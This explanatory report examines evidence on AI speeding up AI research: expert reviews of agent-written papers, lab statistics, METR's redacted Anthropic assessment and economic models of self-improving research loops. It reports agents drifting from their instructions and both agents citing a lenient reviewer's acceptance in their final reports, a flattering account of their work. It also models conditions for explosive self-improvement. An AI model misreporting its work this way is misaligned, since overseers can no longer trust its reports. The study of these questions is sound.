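Finally, the agents gradually stopped following their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. A page limit is as easy to check as anything in ordinary programming. On a project lasting days, an agent has to repeatedly condense its record of earlier work, and instructions can get lost.

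These labels are a matter of judgement. Some of the paper's co-authors thought the agents had reasoned badly or become locked into an idea, not that they lacked creativity.

### Good criticism that didn't help

The agents received plenty of criticism. Each could send drafts to three outside reviewing tools and to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS form. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the experts' objections.

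| Weakness | The expert's objection | The AI reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN: claim that no detector can work | "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts | Six hand-designed measures can't establish it |
| TabPFN: little that is new | Repeats two earlier papers | Largely confirms an existing result |
| Personas: choice of traits | They "appear hand-picked" | "the friendliest possible case" |
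| Personas: measuring traits by word counts | "weak and potentially circular" | A word list may measure the topic instead |
| Personas: writing | "dense and heavily hedged" | A 40-line block arguing with imaginary reviewers |

The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, which made their papers more honest but didn't strengthen the weak experiments. The TabPFN reviewer, Viet Nguyen, praised the thorough list of limitations but gave the lowest possible score. The AI reviews also mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports.

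A failed test shows a programming agent what to fix. A reviewer may be just as accurate in judging that an experiment is too small or a question badly chosen, but the agent still has to work out a better project. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a gap between generating research and verifying it. If the AI reviews are reliable, developers could use them as a training reward, and agents might improve quickly.

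However, the experiment can't show whether the reviews are reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewer was also more generous than the experts, usually giving "Weak Reject" to papers they rejected outright. A fairer test would include strong papers, such as the original researchers' own, to see whether the AI reviewer could pick them out.

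### A second model

To see whether the model or OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, under the same time limit and model budget. This time the agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly a hundred hours unused. It spent most of the money on a series of hypotheses before testing one at a larger scale, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. The resulting paper had badly formatted figures and no novel contribution.

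The agent found and used a dataset with a real change in it, which the first agent had mostly failed to do. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the failures weren't specific to one model or agent program. But their evidence from this run covers only one of the two questions and consists of their own account, not an overall score from one of the paper's researchers.

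### How much two rejections show

The verdicts on two papers can't establish much about a success rate. If agents had the 30% chance of a weak acceptance that the collaborators predicted, both papers would still be rejected 49% of the time. The content of the reviews is stronger evidence, because the scores were at or near the bottom of the scale and the same faults appeared in every run. The NeurIPS experiments also support trusting the low scores, since reviewers there were better at recognising poor papers than good ones.

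The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote, in an aside he marked as unsuitable for a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's. An agent with a good but different idea might therefore get less credit than it deserved. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they chose the questions and interpreted the logs. To limit this bias, they published the reviews and agent logs, except those for the paper that was still confidential.

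Kirgis and colleagues don't think a longer deadline would have changed the result, since the Claude agents left so much of their time unused, but better models might. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers in pilot runs with reasoning switched off, so more thinking does improve its performance. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 have also done much better on scored research, including the NanoGPT speedrun. But when they asked Fable 5 to study the pilot runs and improve the agents' instructions, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them fixed the main problems. The team couldn't use Fable 5 as the researcher because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5.

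They also mention a similar study of the natural sciences by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, in which specialised AI systems wrote full papers and experts compared them with the originals. The originals were already public, so the systems could have seen them, and the experts hadn't written them. The study therefore lacks two of the main advantages of a shadow evaluation, although the experts had no paper of their own to defend.

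The contrast with ordinary software is clearer than the success rate. In an earlier experiment by mostly the same team, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app in OpenClaw without help. The research agents handled engineering of similar difficulty, but experts rejected their papers. How much this would slow down a leading laboratory depends on how much of its progress comes from open-ended questions like these rather than from improving known scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the proportions.

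## Records from the laboratories and an outside assessment

A laboratory is in the best position to say how much of its progress comes from open-ended questions and how much from improving known scores, if anyone can. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and Anthropic let METR examine unpublished internal data. Nearly all of these figures come from the companies' own counts, polls or estimates, and some measure something narrower than their names suggest.

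### Anthropic's own figures

In June 2026, in the essay that described its next-step test, Anthropic reported that Claude had become the main writer of its code. By the company's account, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of merged code, meaning changes that engineers have accepted into the company's shared programs (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*). The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

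The 80% doesn't measure how much human work Claude replaced, either. If total output rose eightfold and Claude wrote 87.5% of it, people would still be writing as much code as before.

Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to research. The company gives each new model the same kind of test, which is to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released, reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. This is performance engineering, where results can be checked almost as well as code with a test suite. The code in the test evidently had a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already spent almost two years removing waste, METR's best agent saved about 1.5%.

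Anthropic also reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Of the June figures, this one is the most relevant to work that is hard to check. It is also hard to interpret, because someone has to decide what counts as success when the task doesn't specify it.

In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its research and development AI does. On this index Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the work Claude led as work it does from start to finish under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index has the weaknesses of any language-model judge. Who led a project is also a vaguer question than who wrote a line of code. If a researcher suggests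 an experiment in one sentence and Claude does everything after that, the rater has to decide how much the suggestion counts. Claude's share of the progress could also be much larger or smaller than its share of the work.

Tom's Hardware noted that nobody outside Anthropic had audited the June figures. Anthropic published them days after filing to go public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. It also has a reason to make its progress look slow, because its safety policy sets out demanding steps it must take once AI has doubled the pace of progress.

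### OpenAI's research intern

In the post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a model, so the intern needs little research taste. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

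*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported figures from OpenAI showing that a person had to step in on over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* used a revised method to estimate the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, it rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October, a person still had to help with or take over about two-thirds of the longer tasks. The task lengths are also OpenAI's estimates.

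Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Two of the rates below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
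| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

Ease of checking doesn't fully explain what agents do well. Code for serving models, in the last row, ranks low even though a program can test whether it returns the same answers faster or more cheaply. But this code also has to run on many machines at once, and a small test may miss the faults that appear at full load. The tasks may also be longer than those in the first two rows. The low rate for building environments is easier to explain because, as Greenblatt pointed out, it is hard to tell a good environment from a flawed one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives broader rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work which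 looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may reflect which tasks its researchers chose to give agents. As people learn what agents are good at, they give them more of those tasks, and the success rate rises even if the model stays the same. Researchers who trust a better model may also give it harder tasks, which would lower the success rate.

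OpenAI's researchers are using agents more. At the company's list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and those of the heaviest-using tenth cost $23,000 or more. At the $150 an hour that METR used for human labour, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, so the median researcher's agents now cost about twice as much as a researcher. These figures don't measure how much research OpenAI gets from the spending.

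OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind two recent models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These are recollections from a small group, but they are consistent with the expert reviews of AI-written papers, which found that agents were good at the engineering but poor at the thinking.

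### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the most thorough outside check on records of this kind. Its staff worked on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October, and it appeared on 5 November. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on agents, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic denied a small number of METR's requests for data. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but the companies provide access and free use of their models.

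In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could reveal only that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Readers can follow the part about benchmark scores in outline, but have to take most of the rest on trust.

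### Benchmark scores at twice the earlier pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. The most important published figure is METR's finding that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

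The writer Ramez Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each gain of about five points on Epoch's index has gone with a doubling in the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Epoch puts the recent trend at 14 points a year, which would make that length seven times greater each year. If the rate doubled, the length would grow 49 times greater in one year, which would take two years at the recent rate.

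*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. The figure can fall this much if a laboratory starts behind and catches up. Suppose the leading models improve by 14 points a year and one laboratory's models by only 10. If that laboratory then improves by 19 points in a year, it is moving 1.9 times as fast as before but only about 1.4 times as fast as the leaders had been. METR considered this explanation, and also the possibility that Anthropic's models were less tuned to the tests than those of its rivals.

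Philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar figure using a different method. According to Rodriguez, he argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for the jump, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still reach the models in large steps.

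Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, weaken Ord's objection somewhat. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate, but the unreleased ones don't. Including them raised the estimate to about 1.9 times, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks). The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also replies that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. That may well be true, but the argument then rests on evidence that outsiders can't examine.

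OpenAI's data show a much smaller change. The iXBT article reports that, on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, progress has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 1.17 times Epoch's rate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two companies' indexes may include different benchmarks and the periods don't match. But if AI assistance alone had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI's researchers, who also use agents heavily, should probably have sped up by more than 17%.

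### Progress on tasks that have answers

METR's claim covers well-specified tasks. The benchmarks in the index need a program or an answer key to score them, so they are mostly tasks that a developer can also use for training. Verifier's law implies that models should improve fastest on these tasks. Progress on an index like this could therefore speed up sharply while models' ability to choose a good experiment improved at the old rate.

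METR listed this focus on checkable tasks among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. It also might have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and to reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. But METR might instead have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently, further automation could speed research up more, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. This difference between the index and real-world effects is clearest in mathematics, where Rodriguez reports that scores haven't sped up much even though models have begun to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. A benchmark made of problems with known answers has little room left to show this progress.

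Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI later published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a different way to track progress. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.33 gives a perplexity of 10.3, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10.3 equally likely tokens. Perplexity on held-out text takes little compute to measure, and the score leaves no room for argument if every model is tested on the same text. However, it does not measure what a model learns after pre-training.

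### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it the company would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure without AI would be 1.08. METR's staff reached the 80% estimate by judgement after seeing all the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of their reasoning.

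Rodriguez describes the parts that remain public. One is that the acceleration seems to have begun in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. This timing is weak evidence, because METR itself thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. METR's stronger argument is that the acceleration lasted. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it continued.

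One staff researcher told METR that promising directions had appeared because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A laboratory would work this way if small experiments could show with little effort whether an idea works. The account also fits the argument that agents help most where researchers can try every idea instead of choosing well among them. The interview doesn't cover how many of those directions still worked in larger models.

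METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute is only one of the inputs that cost money. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't show how much came from AI. They didn't have METR's access to internal data, and outsiders can't check how METR's staff used that access.

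METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Most of the acceleration came from researchers who used Claude as an assistant, but Anthropic's staff described "signs of life" in several parts of the process, and METR expects autonomous contributions to play a larger role soon. METR's assessment matches OpenAI's accounts of its own ideas and the index on which Claude leads a quarter of the work under human supervision.

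METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further in the next 12 months. It considered algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no convincing evidence of a significant bottleneck. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view changed several times as new information arrived. Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding is surprising because frontier-scale runs cost too much to repeat, which suggests that a shortage of experiment compute would slow Anthropic down. Small experiments may be a better guide than the public evidence shows. Or Anthropic may accept more unproven changes than a careful statistician would, and benefit overall because enough of them work.

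Some sceptics changed their minds after reading the assessment. Greenblatt, who had argued that most research at AI companies is hard to check, had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Rodriguez reports that he now says he was seriously wrong. According to her, the economist Karthik Tadepalli also tested the claim on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

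### How well people judge their own speed

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These are estimates of uplift, which is how many times more work researchers get done with AI help. Uplift differs from acceleration, which is how many times faster the models improve, because research also needs computing power and time. The poll was informal and ran partly on Slack.

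People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) refers to newer data on how AI accelerates developers. By then METR thought AI was probably speeding them up, but its new estimate was unreliable because many developers refused to do tasks without AI. The trial's finding about self-assessment still applies. The programmers overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for the same error would turn 12 into 8. No one has measured whether the error shrinks or grows as the tools improve.

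Even an accurate count of work done can overstate the gain in value. Suppose a researcher used to run only the most useful analysis each week and now runs the 12 most useful. If the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the laboratory gets about 3.1 times the value from 12 times as many analyses.

The wording of the question also matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post, tried to clarify an earlier claim of a fourfold uplift. On one straightforward reading, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy keeping its present AI tools or giving them up and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. The speedup would apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post called such an uplift very unlikely at the time.

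OpenAI asked 101 research staff the more concrete question of what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team of ten would accept shrinking to six to keep its agents, the agents make each person as productive as about 1.7 people without them, far below the 12 from the other survey. The two surveys took place at different companies, and people are reluctant to trade away colleagues partly because they would lose what those colleagues know. Even so, two reasonable ways of asking researchers how much AI helps them can give answers that differ by a factor of seven.

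Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that doubling progress would need an uplift of about ten. The estimate comes from an economic model whose assumptions are as open to question as the poll. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the report in May. Much of the argument relied on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and its argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research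 a great deal long before it could do all of it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence outside the published case, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed based on the published case alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February document relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see.

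### Short horizons on real tasks

Naam is sceptical for a different reason. Forecasters often extend METR's chart of time horizons, and Naam compared such forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have reported about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, he put the horizon on real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons forecast from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, at roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

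The 16-minute figure includes an upward adjustment because researchers sometimes assign ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. The standard curve relating success to task length gives a similar answer without the adjustment. OpenAI's two October success rates were 46% for tasks of about 3 hours and 35% for tasks about twice as long. The curve through those points reaches 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. These figures are far apart because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a forecaster quoting the 50% figure and a sceptic quoting the 80% figure can seem to disagree completely while describing the same agents. Neither figure is precise, because the curve extends well outside the range of the two points.

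Some of the gap between forecasts and records comes from how task length is measured. METR estimates how long a task would take a skilled programmer who doesn't know the particular code, and an expert in that code can be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own code. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten still leaves a large gap, a factor of about three or four.

Naam blames the rest on benchmarks, which leave out messy work that is hard to score. The gap is the most direct evidence from inside a laboratory that agents do worse where checks are weak. But a real task may be hard because no test exists, because the agent lacks background knowledge that the researcher has, or because she described the task badly. Nobody has used the companies' data to separate these causes.

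Naam's reading is compatible with METR's. OpenAI's figures count only tasks that agents finished on their own, so they exclude a task that needed one small correction from a person, even if the agent saved her a day. METR concluded that most of the acceleration comes from this kind of shared work. Short autonomous horizons are evidence against claims that AI can soon do research alone, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it already speeds people up.

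Naam also criticises Anthropic for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI. No outside group has yet published an assessment of OpenAI equivalent to METR's, although Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of evaluators inside the company.

### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. This counts if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial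 part of it. The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is easier to reach.

In public, Anthropic went from denying that it had met the threshold to declaring it met in about three months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI speeds research up, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
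| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model doesn't meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it, judging by what it expects of future models |

The August statement was already less firm inside the company than outside. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the risk report called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its main assessment, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed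 its threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it hadn't. The confidence interval for such a number runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it hardly matters whether 1.97 counts as "less than 2".

Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in the August assessment because its most concrete evaluations were beginning to saturate, meaning that models scored so high on them that further gains no longer registered. Even a benchmark with checkable results can stop measuring progress once models have mastered it.

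Anthropic says it based its November determination on expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is consistent with the previous day's system card, which covered a single existing model. The determination is harder to check than the August statement because Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish the forecasts behind it. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or the date.

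There is good reason to let expectations count, because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, and a company that waits for the trend to appear will make its safety decisions late. In its first prospectus, of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred.

On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would within weeks publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where the company stood against the policy. Four days later, the Mythos 5.2 system card repeated that more on the overall trend would come soon. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that the company had met its threshold, so the main public notice was a paragraph in a document for investors.

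## Economic models of a self-improving software loop

A laboratory whose researchers get ten times as much done won't improve its models ten times as fast, because the researchers also need computing power for their experiments and the easiest ideas run out first. Economists have standard models of both effects, and since 2025 several researchers have used them to estimate how much faster AI progress becomes when researchers are more productive. Their estimates depend heavily on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

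### How labour and experiment compute combine

The models treat research as a product with two inputs. Research labour, *L*, is the thinking, coding and analysis that people or AI systems do. Experiment compute, *K*, is the computing power they spend on trying ideas. A common formula for research output, *F*, is

*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is zero, a laboratory needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, so extra labour without extra compute adds nothing. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^γ *L*^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

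Suppose that labour rises tenfold, compute stays fixed and the two have equal weight. If σ = 1, output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and output rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. More labour shrinks only the second term in the denominator, so output can never exceed twice its original level.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
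|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling on output, but the ceiling may be high. At σ = 0.8, it is 16 times the original output, so it would hardly matter for years.

### When the loop sustains itself

Research output must then lead to better algorithms. Economists measure this improvement by algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when a laboratory can reach the same ability with half the training compute. As an example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

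The usual equation for the rate of improvement is

d*A*/d*t* = θ *A*^φ *F*^λ

where θ is a constant and λ is at most 1, because researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. If it is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues, φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken ever more research.

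Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, close the loop by supposing that a laboratory has an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let it run more copies on the same chips, and the copies find better algorithms. With all hardware held fixed, they show that growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

| Substitution between labour and compute | Condition for explosive growth |
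|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits research output, so the extra copies eventually stop helping. Growth can then keep speeding up only if old ideas make new ones easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI.

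For the other two cases, suppose φ = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5. If σ = 1, the sum is 0.75, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 19% longer than the one before. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1, and each doubling eventually takes the same amount of time. Raising λ to 0.7 would make each doubling take about 13% less time than the last if σ is above 1, but progress would still slow if σ = 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or hardware. They distinguish it from full automation. In the example with σ = 1, AI does all the research and progress still slows down. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

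### Where checking enters the models

The formulas have no term for how easily a researcher can check a result, but checking affects both inputs. If no quick, small-scale test exists, a laboratory has to run a large experiment or ask a person to judge, and the experiment or the person's judgment becomes the scarce input.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how human labour limits research capacity. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, research capacity can't exceed *L*/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), however much computing power the AI gets. Here *L* is human labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, assumed to be below 1.

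| Share of tasks that AI can do | Ceiling on capacity if σ is near 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| One half | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |

A laboratory that still needs human judgement for half its work would hit the limit quickly, but one that needs it for a twentieth might not be affected by the limit for a long time. No company has published a figure for α. The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute, because tests cover code better than other parts of research.

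Whitfill and Wu measure compute as the number of experiments near frontier scale that a laboratory can run, multiplied by a factor, *x*, for how well it can extrapolate from smaller ones. If a run a thousandth of the size gives a reliable answer, *x* is 1,000. A constant *x* doesn't affect whether the loop takes off. But if AI systems became better than people at extrapolating, *x* would rise as they improved, which would have the same effect as a growing supply of chips.

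Research taste has a similar effect, since someone who chooses experiments well gets more from each one. In the example with σ = 0.5 and ten times the labour, output was 1.8 times the original. Doubling labour to 20 times raises output only to 1.9 times the original, while doubling what each experiment yields instead raises it to 3.3 times. If compute is the scarce input, AI that picks better experiments therefore helps far more than AI that writes code faster. There is still little evidence about models' taste on unscored problems.

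AI may also speed up only some parts of building a model. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose computing needs add up. If both need the same amount of computing and AI cuts one to a tenth, the total falls to 55% of what it was, a gain of 1.8 times. Further work on that process can't take the gain past 2 times. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. This could produce a "growth spurt", in which progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stalls on the part that AI can't improve. Some easily checked work also has a limit, since a GPU kernel that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can only get twice as fast.

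### Estimating substitution from what laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly. A company that wants to do research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ can be inferred from the size of that shift. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

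With raw computing power as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, tenfold labour in the worked example would raise output 4.6 times, and the loop could take off. When the input was instead the number of near-frontier experiments that the computing power could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, so the natural reading is that σ is about zero and extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

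Both results come from the same price data. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought a lot more of it, so compute seems to have replaced labour. But frontier models grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The choice between the estimates depends on whether researchers need experiments near the frontier, which depends on how well small runs predict large ones.

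The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests a very different split. The size of the ratio doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but a changing ratio would bias both estimates. Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate for frontier experiments could be "badly wrong", because a fixed ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed. The fixed ratio also makes research compute, the outcome in the regression, a rescaled version of the training compute on the other side of the equation, which helps explain why that regression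 fits 98% of the variation.

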